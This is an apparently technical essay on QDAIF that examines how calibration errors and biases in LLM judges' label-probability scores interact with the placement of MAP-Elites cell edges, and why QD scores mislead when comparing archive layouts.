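No published study appears to test QDAIF's two-label score on contested political questions. Bradley and colleagues' human study covers only vegetables and stories, and its readers sorted texts into broad categories. The closest test is by Ornstein and colleagues, who also turned label probabilities into a continuous score.

In one study, GPT-3 labeled each sentence on economic or social policy in 18 British party manifestos from 1987 to 2010. A sentence's score was the probability of "Conservative" minus the probability of "Liberal", and a manifesto's position was the average over its sentences. These positions correlated with expert ratings at 0.92 on economic policy and 0.80 on social policy.

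This is good evidence for placing manifestos but weaker evidence for placing a single short text. Suppose a judge is completely certain about every sentence. A manifesto with 70% conservative sentences and 30% liberal ones then averages 0.4, and one with a 55 to 45 split averages 0.1. Averaging puts the manifestos in a plausible order even though no sentence's score reflects the strength of its stance. A text in QDAIF's archive has only one score, so averaging can't help place it.

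Ornstein and colleagues' other tests use single texts. GPT-3 got the direction of sentiment right for 88.4% of 945 tweets about Supreme Court rulings. The comparison scores came from the three researchers' own labels of positive, neutral or negative, so they measure agreement among readers. A mildly disappointed tweet and a furious one both score −1 if all three researchers call them negative. GPT-4 gave one label a probability above 99% for more than 70% of the tweets, so those probabilities can show little difference in how strong the sentiment is. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar concentration on one answer when models use rating scales.

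The result most favourable to label probabilities comes from 935 political advertisements. GPT-3's scores for their tone correlated with expert ratings about as strongly as scores derived from thousands of comparisons by paid workers did. Some of GPT-3's disagreements with the experts resemble the case of the ashamed author. The experts classed certain gloomy or hostile advertisements as positive because they attacked no specific opponent.

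A harder test is whether confidence can separate moderate from extreme texts on the same side, since a text can be unmistakably Republican without being far to the right. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) used 899 tweets by members of the US Congress, each rated by about 20 people from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). They asked language models for a number on the same scale. They also trained conventional classifiers on about a million tweets to recognise each party's style, and used the difference between a tweet's two party scores as its position. None of the classifiers matched the best language models, and they were especially weak at capturing differences within a party.

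Fabozzi, Kim and Goetzmann (2026), in *Beyond Sentiment Classification*, found a similar gap for emotions. Two trained annotators rated the intensity of each emotion in short phrases from 0 to 100. A popular emotion classifier's label scores agreed poorly with these ratings, with concordance between 8% and 56% across seven emotions. GPT-4, asked for the intensity directly, did better on all seven, with 53% to 79%. But concordance also falls when scores are in the right order but on the wrong scale, and the classifier is a much smaller model than GPT-4. Small models that the researchers trained on the intensity ratings did not exceed 54% for any emotion, so part of the gap probably comes from the difference in models rather than from using label scores.

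It is less clear that asking for a number improves the placement of whole manifestos. Le Mens and Gallego report better results from asking for a number than Ornstein and colleagues got from label probabilities, but Ornstein and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 directly was little or no better than their GPT-3 scores. The findings probably differ because Ornstein and colleagues gave GPT-4 each manifesto as a single text, while Le Mens and Gallego scored sentences separately and averaged the scores. Le Mens and Gallego also got worse results when they gave the model a manifesto as a single text.

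Models that are asked for positions can do very well on long documents. Benoit and colleagues had several models summarise 235 manifestos in 21 languages and rate the summaries on six issues. The average ratings often correlated with expert surveys at 0.87 to 0.92. Two halves of the same expert panel typically correlate at about 0.90, so there was little room for improvement. Decentralisation was an exception, apparently because nearly all the manifestos favoured it, whatever experts believed about the parties.

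Agreement is lower for short arguments. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) used 22 models to place 23,228 arguments from the British television debate *Question Time* on a left-right scale. For 100 of the arguments, people compared pairs and chose the more left-wing or right-wing one. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, individual models' rankings scored between 0.52 and 0.80 against the human ranking. Where both people and models were confident, the best models reached about 0.85. Models can therefore recover much of the human order, but they are least reliable on the ambiguous texts that a two-label score tends to push towards the middle. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.626 between three model judges and three human readers, on 100 responses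 from the condition where the judges disagreed most.

Asking the judge directly for a number at least targets the strength of the stance, but the answer depends on the scale offered. Jo and colleagues had five recent models rate the same texts on different scales, for example from −5 to 5 instead of from 0 to 10. Changing one feature of the scale moved scores by about a tenth of the scale's length on average, and moved about 20% of texts into a different third of the scale. Detailed scoring instructions did not reduce the effect.

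## Calibration errors and the cells they change

The program uses a stance score only to choose a cell, so some errors that would spoil a table of scores do not affect the archive. With well-placed cell edges, every text can still go in the right cell if the judge distorts all scores in the same way, but not if the distortion varies from text to text.

### Why moving the edges can replace correcting the score

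Suppose a text belongs at position *u* on the stance axis, from 0 to 1, but the judge gives it the score *s* = *g*(*u*), where the function *g* describes the distortion. Assume *g* is strictly increasing, so the more positive of two texts always gets the higher score. The program could then recover *u* by applying the inverse of *g* to every score.

A text belongs in the cell between the edges *a* and *c* if *u* is at least *a* and below *c*. Since *g* preserves order, applying it to all three quantities leaves the inequalities true:

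$$a \le u < c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad g(a) \le s < g(c).$$

On the left, the program corrects the score and keeps the original edges. On the right, it keeps the judge's score and moves each edge to its value under *g*. Every text lands in the same cell either way, so it competes with the same texts. MAP-Elites uses the stance score only to assign texts to cells, so two runs that made the same random choices would end with identical archives.

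Conversely, any choice of cell edges amounts to a correction of the score. Cell 13 begins at 0.95 in QDAIF's custom layout and at 0.65 in the uniform layout. Using the custom edges therefore has the same effect as correcting a score of 0.95 to 0.65 and then dividing the axis into equal steps.

All this depends on *g* being strictly increasing. Where *g* is flat, texts at different positions get the same score, so neither method can separate them.

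### Overconfidence

An overconfident judge gives scores too close to 0 and 1. A simple model of this multiplies the log-odds by a constant *T* greater than 1. If *w* is the log-odds of the position where the text belongs, the judge's log-odds are

$$z = T\,w.$$

Suppose *T* is 2 and the judge scores a text at 0.95. Dividing the text's log-odds, 2.94, by *T* gives 1.47, which the logistic function converts to a corrected score of 0.81. With uniform edges, the program puts the text in cell 19, although it belongs in cell 16. Every text with a corrected score above 0.81 also ends up in cell 19, so texts that should occupy four cells compete for one. With custom edges, the same text lands in cell 13 instead of cell 11.

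Dividing the log-odds by *T* undoes the error. Researchers call this temperature scaling, because a language model's temperature setting divides its logits in the same way. Moving the edges instead works equally well. The table shows where the upper nine uniform edges would move if *T* were 2, next to QDAIF's custom edges. The last column gives the *T* that would make each custom edge the right replacement.

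| Uniform edge | Moved for *T* = 2 | Custom edge | *T* implied by the custom edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.599 | 0.80 | 6.9 |
| 0.60 | 0.692 | 0.90 | 5.4 |
| 0.65 | 0.775 | 0.95 | 4.8 |
| 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.96 | 3.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.900 | 0.97 | 3.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.941 | 0.98 | 2.8 |
| 0.85 | 0.970 | 0.985 | 2.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.99 | 2.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 1.8 |

A text scored at 0.95 falls between the moved edges 0.941 and 0.970, so it lands in cell 16, where it belongs. The custom edges don't match any single value of *T*. They correct scores near the middle far more than scores near the end, so if the goal is equal steps, they suit a judge whose overconfidence decreases as opinions get stronger.

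### A constant lean toward one label

A judge may also favour one label word whatever the text says. Such a lean adds a constant *b* to the log-odds:

$$z = w + b.$$

With *b* = 1, the judge gives every text odds of "positive" that are 2.7 times what they should be. How much this changes the archive depends heavily on where the cell edges are.

| Text belongs at | Judge's score | Uniform cell: right → actual | Custom cell: right → actual |
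|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.053 | 0 → 1 | 4 → 7 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 4 → 8 | 9 → 9 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 10 → 14 | 10 → 10 |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 16 → 18 | 11 → 12 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 19 → 19 | 13 → 16 |

With uniform edges, the lean moves neutral texts four cells and leaves the strongly positive text where it was. With custom edges, the neutral text stays in its wide middle cell, but the text that belongs at 0.95 moves three cells. A user who checked only the neutral texts in a custom archive would therefore miss the error.

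The lean also makes the low end of the archive harder to fill. Cell 0 of the custom layout holds texts that score below 0.005. With *b* = 1, a text's score without the lean would have to be below about 0.002 for the text to be placed there.

Moving the cell edges corrects a constant lean, because adding *b* to every text's log-odds preserves the order of the texts. The edge at 0.50 would move to 0.73, and the others would shift by the same amount in log-odds. QDAIF's custom edges are symmetrical about 0.50, so they can offset overconfidence, which pushes scores outwards on both sides, but not an error that pushes all the scores in one direction.

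### Estimating the lean from an empty input

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration, which estimates such a lean without any labelled texts. The user gives the judge the normal prompt, but with something meaningless such as "N/A" in place of the text. A judge without a lean should give both labels equal probability. If it gives "positive" 0.73 instead, the corresponding log-odds of 1 are an estimate of *b*. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds of every real text removes the lean, so a score of 0.98 goes back to 0.95.

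Unlike averaging over both label orders, this also removes a preference for the word "positive" itself.

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* describes a search for stories with happy or tragic endings in which the writing model once produced only a link to a Google Books page. The judge gave this output a score of 0.562 on the happy side, or log-odds of 0.25. If the link has no bearing on endings, that 0.25 is the judge's bias toward happy endings. This small bias would still move a story that should score 0.95 from cell 13 to cell 14.

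The method's weakness is that the judge may not treat an input without content as neutral. It might read "N/A" as a refusal to answer, for instance, and label it "negative". In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) instead asked the model for a random number within the rating scale, in ten different wordings, and averaged the probabilities it gave to each number. An unbiased model would give every number the same probability, so their method lowers the logits of numbers that received too much probability and raises the others. A second version puts the instructions for the rating task before the request for a random number.

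The five open models tested were biased towards different scores: Llama and Prometheus towards the highest, Gemma towards the lowest and the highest, and Qwen and Mistral towards the number 1. These biases also changed with the task and the range of the scale. An estimate of *b* from one prompt therefore should not be reused for another, for example when the labels change from "positive" and "negative" to "horror" and "romance".

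Asato and colleagues compared the corrections on four rating tasks. On sentence similarity, the mean squared error of the ratings fell from 3.01 without correction to 1.57 with the task-specific random numbers and 1.49 with the older empty input. On summaries, it fell from 2.15 to 1.02 with the random numbers and 1.40 with the empty input. Rank correlations with human ratings also improved, but that benefit would not extend to QDAIF. On a scale of several numbers, each number has its own bias, so removing the biases can change which text gets the higher average. With only two labels, the correction is a single constant, which shifts all the texts in the same direction without changing their order.

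Such probes are limited because a judge's preferences without a text can differ from its errors on real texts. In the fourth task, the models rated the helpfulness of answers from 0 to 4. Four of the five models gave most answers a 3, though human raters gave 4 most often. When asked for random numbers, however, the models showed little preference for 3, so the correction raised the probability of 3 even further.

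### Leans that vary from text to text

Suppose the judge's lean depends on how a text is written, so that it adds 1 to the log-odds of opinions in polished prose and subtracts 1 from those in a regional dialect. A polished text that belongs at 0.60 then scores 0.80, while a dialect text that belongs at 0.75 scores 0.52. In the uniform layout, the texts belong in cells 12 and 15 but land in cells 16 and 10, which reverses their order.

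Moving the cell edges cannot correct the order of the two texts. An edge between their scores, 0.52 for the dialect text and 0.80 for the polished one, puts the dialect text in the lower cell, and without such an edge the two share a cell. A strictly increasing correction of the score cannot help either, because it keeps the dialect text's score below the polished text's.

The program can subtract a different constant for each group, which amounts to having two sets of edges. Someone first has to identify which texts are in dialect and measure each group's lean, usually with the help of human ratings.

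Whether a bias in the judge changes the order of texts depends on what the archive contains. If every text is about vegetables, a bias that varies with topic is the same for all of them, so it doesn't change their order, and moving the cell edges can correct it. Wording and length differ among texts in the same archive, so biases that depend on them can change the order.

Most of the evidence on wording comes from judges of quality. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2024 papers in which judges favoured texts to which language models assign high probability, which tend to be fluent and conventional. In the paper's own experiments, four models rated English–German translations ten times each. Three of the models gave their most frequent score more often when the sentences were fluent, although the correlations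 were modest (0.19 to 0.31). Source sentence length had only a weak effect, and its direction differed between models.

Sato and colleagues also found that the scores clustered around one value more for well-resourced languages such as German and Chinese than for Nepali and Sinhala. Dialect could plausibly have an effect too, but they compared only languages. A preference for fluent text might push the stance scores of fluent texts towards "positive", or towards whichever label is correct. In the second case the judge would be more confident about fluent texts, which corresponds to a value of *T* that varies from text to text.

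### Texts in the wrong order

Some ordering errors don't follow from any feature a program could measure. The judge misjudges one text but not a similar one. Bradley and colleagues print an example in the results for their simplest baseline. The two readers in their human study also sorted that baseline's texts by stance.

| What the author says | Cell | Readers' average, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Likes vegetables and fruit but finds tofu and seitan boring | 6 | 1.0 |
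| Likes vegetables but isn't keen on eating them | 9 | 0.5 |
| Prefers large amounts of plant foods, with a little meat and seafood | 19 | 0.75 |

The readers ranked the text about tofu highest of these three, but the judge ranked it lowest. With the default custom edges, cell 6 covers scores from 0.04 to 0.05, and cell 19 covers scores from 0.995 up. Only merging nearly the whole axis into one cell would stop the edges from separating these two texts in the wrong order.

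This error may come from the question rather than the judge. Bradley and colleagues suggest that the readers responded to what the author says about vegetables, whereas the question also covered other plant-based foods. A person who enjoys vegetables but dislikes tofu and seitan has no obvious place on a single scale for both. An ambiguous question can produce an ordering error even if the judge and the readers both read the text correctly.

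Dropping the texts the judge is unsure about can make the effect of such errors worse, as Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) show in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*. They had GPT-5-nano rate about 4,000 sentences from minutes of the US Federal Reserve's policy committee, from dovish (favouring lower interest rates) to hawkish (favouring higher ones), and state its confidence in each rating. They then estimated how strongly the committee's stance moved with inflation. Human labels gave a slope of 0.0855 and the model's ratings gave 0.0477. Keeping only the sentences with a confidence above 90 lowered the model's slope further, to 0.0261.

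The remedy, a filter on label probability, would also empty the middle of QDAIF's archive, because a middle stance score indicates that the judge gave no label a high probability.

### What post-training does to calibration

Bradley and colleagues attribute their judge's uneven scores to post-training, the stage in which a language model that has already learned to predict text learns to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. They cite a 2021 paper by Jiang and colleagues, which found that language models' confidence in their answers was often a poor guide to accuracy. They also cite OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which showed that the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before post-training and that the match was noticeably worse afterwards.

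Later work suggests that the kind of post-training matters. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on the training objective. In ordinary text prediction, a model's loss is higher the less probability it gave to the word that actually follows. A model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right only 60% of the time could reduce its loss simply by lowering its confidence on them, and training should find such an easy improvement. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers uses the same kind of loss, so the argument applies to it too. It does not apply to training that maximises a reward, because the model may gain nothing from stating 60% instead of 70%.

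They tested this in more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question they drew 50 answers, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Models without post-training were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did as well as large ones. Post-trained models were often overconfident. Among three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, the original and the version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated. The third was much more poorly calibrated. It had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

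This weakens the case for attributing QDAIF's edges to post-training. Its judge had only supervised fine-tuning, on task collections that included sentiment classification, whereas GPT-4's post-training also used rewards based on human preferences. Under Nakkiran and colleagues' argument, the QDAIF judge might have been reasonably well calibrated for "positive" and "negative". However, their experiments used questions with factual or mathematical answers. The judge instead read texts that another model had written during a search, and these may differ a good deal from the judge's training examples.

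The amount of calibration error that a single *T* can correct also varies. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a calibration error of 0.195 for a model trained with DPO, meaning that its confidence and accuracy differed by about 20 percentage points on average. Temperature scaling, which corrects overconfidence that multiplies all log-odds by the same constant, reduced the error to 0.113, so more than half of the error was of some other kind. Additional training aimed at calibration reduced the error to 0.024.

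Calibration error differs greatly between model generations. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its chosen answer an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time. These gaps would correspond to a *T* of about 1.2 for GPT-4 and about 16 for GPT-3.5 if treated as overconfidence on a two-label scale. Cell edges tuned to one judge may therefore be badly wrong for its successor.

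### Measurements on judges

Most of this evidence concerns models that answer questions. When a model rates texts, post-training can improve its ratings while distorting their distribution. Sato and colleagues tested four open models before and after post-training by having them rate translations from 0 to 9. The post-trained versions clustered their scores around 8, even where human ratings were distributed quite differently. They still agreed more with human raters than the earlier versions did in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and language pair. All four exceptions involved Gemma, the model whose scores clustered most strongly.

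The post-trained judges order texts better, and changing the archive's cell edges cannot improve the ordering. They also compress most scores into a narrow range, but placing the edges closer together there can partly correct for this as long as the scores still differ. On these results, a post-trained judge is usually the better choice.

Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between ordering and calibration when they audited eight models on 14 qualities of text, including politeness, formality and hawkishness. Each model rated texts from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a rating as correct if it was within a set distance, such as 10 points, of the human rating. GPT-5-mini ordered the texts best, with an average rank correlation of 0.605, but its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 0.466 on average. Qwen2.5-7B's best confidence measure had a calibration error of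 0.180, but the model's rank correlation was 0.427.

For an archive, the correlation is the more important of the two figures, because moving the cell edges can correct poor calibration but can't correct a wrong order. If ratings follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, even the best rank correlation, 0.605, means that the judge puts about 29% of all pairs of texts in the wrong order. Many of these pairs will be close together in stance, and human ratings also contain errors, so the share of serious reversals is probably much smaller.

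One of the confidence measures in the audit uses the same formula as the stance score. The researchers asked four open models whether their own ratings were correct, with "True" and "False" as the labels. The measure's average error ranged from 0.36 to 0.69, compared with 0.18 to 0.23 for the same models when the researchers used the probabilities of the digits in the rating instead. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee calibration. But checking your own rating is a different task from labeling someone else's opinion, so we can't use these figures to estimate how large QDAIF's errors were.

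An average error can also hide where on the scale a judge goes wrong. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without post-training, to predict how GPT-5.4 would rate its answers on a scale from 0 to 9. Its predictions were closer for middling ratings than for very low or very high ones. After training on examples spread about evenly across the scale, it predicted the extremes about as well as the middle. Training on randomly selected examples gave lower accuracy on all four sets of prompts. Zhang and colleagues explain that most of those examples have middling ratings, so the model gets little practice with the others.

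The target in this experiment was another model's rating, and neither model was judging stance. But the same pattern would be a serious problem in QDAIF, because 14 of the 20 custom cells lie below 0.05 or above 0.95. A check of its judge on a random sample of opinions would also need enough texts in each of those narrow cells, or it could miss errors where most of the archive lies.

### Calibration for correctness and the scale of intensity

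Even a perfectly calibrated judge could give the mild endorsement "Vegetables are fine. I'm happy to eat them." the same score as a very enthusiastic text, because calibration only requires scores to match how often the label is right. If 70% of the texts in a collection were positive, a judge that gave all of them 0.70 would also be calibrated, but it would put every text in one cell.

With uniform edges, most of the opinions in Bradley and colleagues' search fell into the two end cells, and they inferred that their judge's calibration was uneven. A well-calibrated judge would produce the same crowding if most of the opinions were clearly for or against vegetables. The counts of texts per cell are consistent with both explanations, so someone would have to label a sample of the texts and compare the labels with the scores to distinguish them.

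The two aims can call for opposite corrections. If a judge gives the mild endorsement a score of 0.90 and the axis is meant to show the probability that "positive" is correct, the score should rise to about 0.99. If the axis is meant to show intensity, and the text is a +1 on a scale from −5 to +5, the score should fall to 0.60. Calibrating the judge against correct labels and then reading the archive as a scale of enthusiasm therefore moves this text, and every other mild but clear opinion, further from its correct position. For either aim, correcting the scores is equivalent to moving the cell edges, as long as the judge orders the texts correctly for that aim.

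## Where the edges between cells are placed

Bradley and colleagues moved the cell edges and left their judge's scores unchanged. They chose the new edges by hand and compared them with equally spaced ones on two tasks. The hand-chosen edges did better on opinions about vegetables but worse on stories.

### The two layouts in log-odds

The uniform layout has an edge at every multiple of 0.05. The custom layout has edges every 0.005 up to 0.02, every 0.01 from there to 0.05, and then at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50. Its edges above 0.50 mirror those below, at 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and so on up to 0.995. Both layouts have 20 cells, and the table shows the lower ten of each.

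| Cell | Custom: stance score | Custom: log-odds | Width | Uniform: stance score | Uniform: log-odds | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–0.005 | below −5.29 | no limit | 0–0.05 | below −2.94 | no limit |
| 1 | 0.005–0.01 | −5.29 to −4.60 | 0.70 | 0.05–0.10 | −2.94 to −2.20 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.01–0.015 | −4.60 to −4.18 | 0.41 | 0.10–0.15 | −2.20 to −1.73 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.015–0.02 | −4.18 to −3.89 | 0.29 | 0.15–0.20 | −1.73 to −1.39 | 0.35 |
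| 4 | 0.02–0.03 | −3.89 to −3.48 | 0.42 | 0.20–0.25 | −1.39 to −1.10 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.03–0.04 | −3.48 to −3.18 | 0.30 | 0.25–0.30 | −1.10 to −0.85 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.04–0.05 | −3.18 to −2.94 | 0.23 | 0.30–0.35 | −0.85 to −0.62 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 0.05–0.10 | −2.94 to −2.20 | 0.75 | 0.35–0.40 | −0.62 to −0.41 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.10–0.20 | −2.20 to −1.39 | 0.81 | 0.40–0.45 | −0.41 to −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.20–0.50 | −1.39 to 0 | 1.39 | 0.45–0.50 | −0.20 to 0 | 0.20 |

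Seven custom cells, 0 to 6, fit inside the first uniform cell. Near the middle, custom cell 9 covers six uniform cells.

The custom edges are crowded near 0 and 1, and they are spaced less evenly in log-odds than the uniform edges. Excluding the two end cells, which have no outer limit, the custom cells are between 0.23 and 1.39 wide, and the uniform cells between 0.20 and 0.75. The main difference is that the custom layout's inner cells extend to log-odds of 5.29 on either side of zero, while the uniform layout's extend only to 2.94. With custom edges, a text whose log-odds rise from 0.2 to 1.2 stays in cell 10, while one whose log-odds rise from 3 to 4 moves from cell 13 to cell 16.

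For stories sorted by both genre and ending, Bradley and colleagues used ten cells on each axis, with edges at 0.005, 0.02, 0.05, 0.20, 0.50 and their mirror images above 0.50. The edges in this shorter list are much closer to evenly spaced in log-odds, with inner cells 0.95 to 1.56 wide.

### Opinions and stories under both layouts

On the opinion task, the uniform layout put most new texts in the end cells and left a middle cell empty. The custom layout spread them more evenly, and the best fitness in each cell was generally higher. Its QD score was also higher (*p* < 0.05 on a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the scores in one group of runs tend to rank above those in the other).

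Bradley and colleagues print elites from five cells of each archive at iteration 1,900. Cells with the same number often cover quite different scores across archives, so the table gives each cell's score range.

| Cell | Uniform layout | Custom layout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–0.05: dislikes the taste and prefers meat, fish, cheese and milk | 0–0.005: finds vegetables "disgusting" |
| 5 | 0.25–0.30: people need the vitamin A, but vegetables taste awful | 0.03–0.04: likes hamburgers better than vegetables, but also claims not to like hamburgers |
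| 10 | 0.50–0.55: good for people's health but not very tasty | 0.50–0.80: likes vegetables because they are healthy, dislikes them because they are boring |
| 15 | 0.75–0.80: a healthy source of vitamin K, but bland | 0.97–0.98: vegetables are healthier than meat and taste better |
| 19 | 0.95–1: a great source of vitamins, but a little boring | 0.995–1: would rather eat vegetables than meat at a restaurant, because they taste better |

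Bradley and colleagues conclude that the custom layout captures a wider range of sentiment, and this is true at the ends of the range. The uniform layout has only one cell for all scores above 0.95, so an enthusiastic text can hold that cell only if its fitness is higher than that of every milder text the judge scores above 0.95. The text that calls vegetables a little boring occupied that cell with a fitness of 0.99.

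In the middle, however, the uniform layout preserves differences that the custom layout would lose. Its elites progress sensibly from "awful" through "not very tasty" to "bland". The last two would share custom cell 10, which would keep only the fitter one. Someone who wants fine distinctions between reservations about vegetables might prefer the uniform archive, even though its QD score is lower.

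The second experiment used the stories about a spy and a politician, scored from horror to romance. This time the uniform layout spread the stories more evenly and reached the higher QD score, again with *p* below 0.05. With custom edges, most stories fell into the middle cells, and cells 0 to 9, on the horror side, lacked high-fitness stories.

The custom layout produced the more extreme stories. In its cell 0, someone plans to poison the politician and make a stew from his organs, and in its cell 19, the spy and the politician are secretly in love. The uniform layout's elites are mostly variations on one burglary. In cell 0, the politician's mansion has lead doors and intruders get shot. In cell 5, it has barbed wire, and by cell 10, the story is only about the theft of jewels and money. In cell 19, a politician catches his wife spying on him and fires her.

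In this experiment, and in the paper's examples of stories from successive iterations, 0 is horror and 1 is romance. In the human study's tables the order is reversed, so cell 0 there corresponds to cell 19 here.

### Whether the results reveal calibration

Bradley and colleagues attribute the opinion result to uneven calibration. They infer from the genre result that the judge's probabilities for "horror" and "romance" follow the actual genre more closely.

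A simpler explanation is that the texts differ. The fitness question for opinions favours clear likes and dislikes, and even a well-calibrated judge would place many of those near 0 or 1. The stories only have to involve a spy and a politician. Most spy stories are neither horror nor romance, so many should score near the middle.

The layout also influences what the writing model produces. In a full custom archive, seven of the 20 elites score below 0.05, compared with one of 20 in a uniform archive. If every elite is equally likely to serve as an example for a new text, an example has a 35% chance of coming from this range in the custom archive and a 5% chance in the uniform one. This may explain why, in the genre experiment, custom cells 0 to 6 together received more stories than uniform cell 0, although they cover the same range of scores. The counts per cell therefore come from two different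 collections of texts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the judge's behaviour.

Some of the printed stories suggest that the genre scores are not especially well calibrated either. In one, a politician called Harry tries to find out what a spy called Nora is up to, while she tries to uncover his secret agenda. The story has no romance, but it is in custom cell 15, which means the judge scored it between 0.97 and 0.98 for romance. A nearly identical story, in which the politician has something hidden in his basement, scored between 0.50 and 0.80. Readers who had to choose between the two labels might well choose "romance" for the first story because nothing frightening happens in it, but 97% seems too high.

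The human study allows a rough check, because two readers labelled each text as neutral or as one of the two extremes. The table shows their average labels for the four comparison methods, with the extremes counted as 0 and 1 and neutral as 0.5. Each average covers four texts.

| Custom cell | Judge's score | Readers, opinions | Readers, genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
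| 6 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.20–0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 13 | 0.95–0.96 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 19 (for genre, the highest available: 16 or 18) | above 0.995 (genre: 0.98–0.995) | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Texts that the judge scored at 0.04 to 0.05 seemed much less one-sided to the readers. This supports the view that the judge was overconfident there, and it favours the custom layout's wide middle cells. But the same pattern appears for genre, where calibration is supposed to be better. The difference between 0.50 and 0.25 in cell 6 depends largely on the opinion about boring tofu and seitan, which both readers called positive. Without it the opinion average falls to 0.33. The table includes too few texts to show that the judge was better calibrated for genre than for sentiment.

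Across the study's 140 texts, the judge's category matched a reader's 73% of the time, as often as the two readers matched each other. When both readers chose the same non-neutral label, the judge agreed 95% of the time. For this comparison, Bradley and colleagues counted custom cells 9 and 10, which cover scores from 0.20 to 0.80, as neutral. The high agreement supports the judge's choice of side, but it has little bearing on whether the next edge should be at 0.95 or 0.97, because the readers had only three categories.

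### QD scores from different layouts

The QD score is also a poor way to choose between layouts, because it sums over different cells for each one. The table shows two invented collections of eight texts, all with a fitness of 0.9.

| Collection | Stance scores | QD score, custom edges | QD score, uniform edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 0.003, 0.012, 0.035, 0.32, 0.62, 0.965, 0.987, 0.998 | 7.2 (8 cells) | 3.6 (4 cells) |
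| Stories | 0.025, 0.22, 0.33, 0.41, 0.56, 0.63, 0.72, 0.975 | 3.6 (4 cells) | 7.2 (8 cells) |

Both columns use the same texts and judge's scores. The custom layout doubles the QD score of the opinions because it has more cells where the opinions are, and it halves the QD score of the stories because it has fewer cells where the stories are. This reproduces the pattern of Bradley and colleagues' two experiments without any difference in calibration.

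*Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) avoids the QD score because that score depends on how a particular archive divides the feature space. Changing the cells can also change which algorithm performs best. *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (2021) describes an experiment with CMA-ME, which adapts the size and direction of its changes as it searches. CMA-ME outperformed both versions of MAP-Elites in the comparison when the archive had 500 × 500 cells. With 100 × 100 cells, its new solutions too often fell into the same cells, and it had to restart more often.

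A fair comparison scores both collections on the same cells. *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties* (2026) does this for several search algorithms by entering all the molecules each one generated into the same type of archive. It repeats the calculation with coarser cells and reports the same qualitative result. Bradley and colleagues similarly score QDAIF and its comparison methods on one layout of cells, so their main results don't have this problem. QDAIF has an advantage there because it is the only one of those methods that uses the cells during its search.

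Both QDAIF layouts have edges at 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, which define eight larger cells. Each cell in either layout lies entirely within one of these larger cells, so the best text in a larger cell is the fittest of the elites already stored there, and the comparison needs only the two final archives. Both invented collections score 3.6 on these eight cells, whichever layout they come from.

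Eight cells can't show whether an archive contains different degrees of enthusiasm above 0.95. Combining the edges from both layouts would give 32 cells. Comparing the layouts this way requires a log of all the texts the search produced, including discarded ones, but no new calls to the judge.

Rescoring can also correct for unstable scores. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) re-evaluates every solution in a finished archive several times and places it in a new archive according to its average feature values. A comparison of layouts could likewise average each text's scores over several prompts or judges, so that neither archive fills a cell because of one odd score.

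Other measures do without cells. Kent, Branke and Mouret (2022) propose a continuous quality-diversity score that avoids an artificial division of the feature space. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) treats each solution as a light that is brightest at its own position and fades with distance. For texts with fitness *fₙ* at positions *xₙ* on a single axis, the score is

$$S=\int \max_n\left[f_n\,e^{-(x-x_n)^2/(2\sigma^2)}\right]dx,$$

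where σ determines how far the light spreads. Dividing by σ√(2π) makes a single text count for exactly its fitness. Two texts of fitness 0.9 then count for 0.9 if they are at the same position, 1.24 if they are σ apart and almost 1.8 if they are far apart. As σ shrinks towards zero, the score approaches the ordinary QD score on a grid so fine that every solution has its own cell.

This removes the sudden change in score when a text crosses an edge, but someone still has to choose the scale of the axis. If the two texts have stance scores of 0.95 and 0.995, they count for 1.21 when measured in stance scores with σ = 0.05, but 1.78 when measured in log-odds with σ = 0.5.

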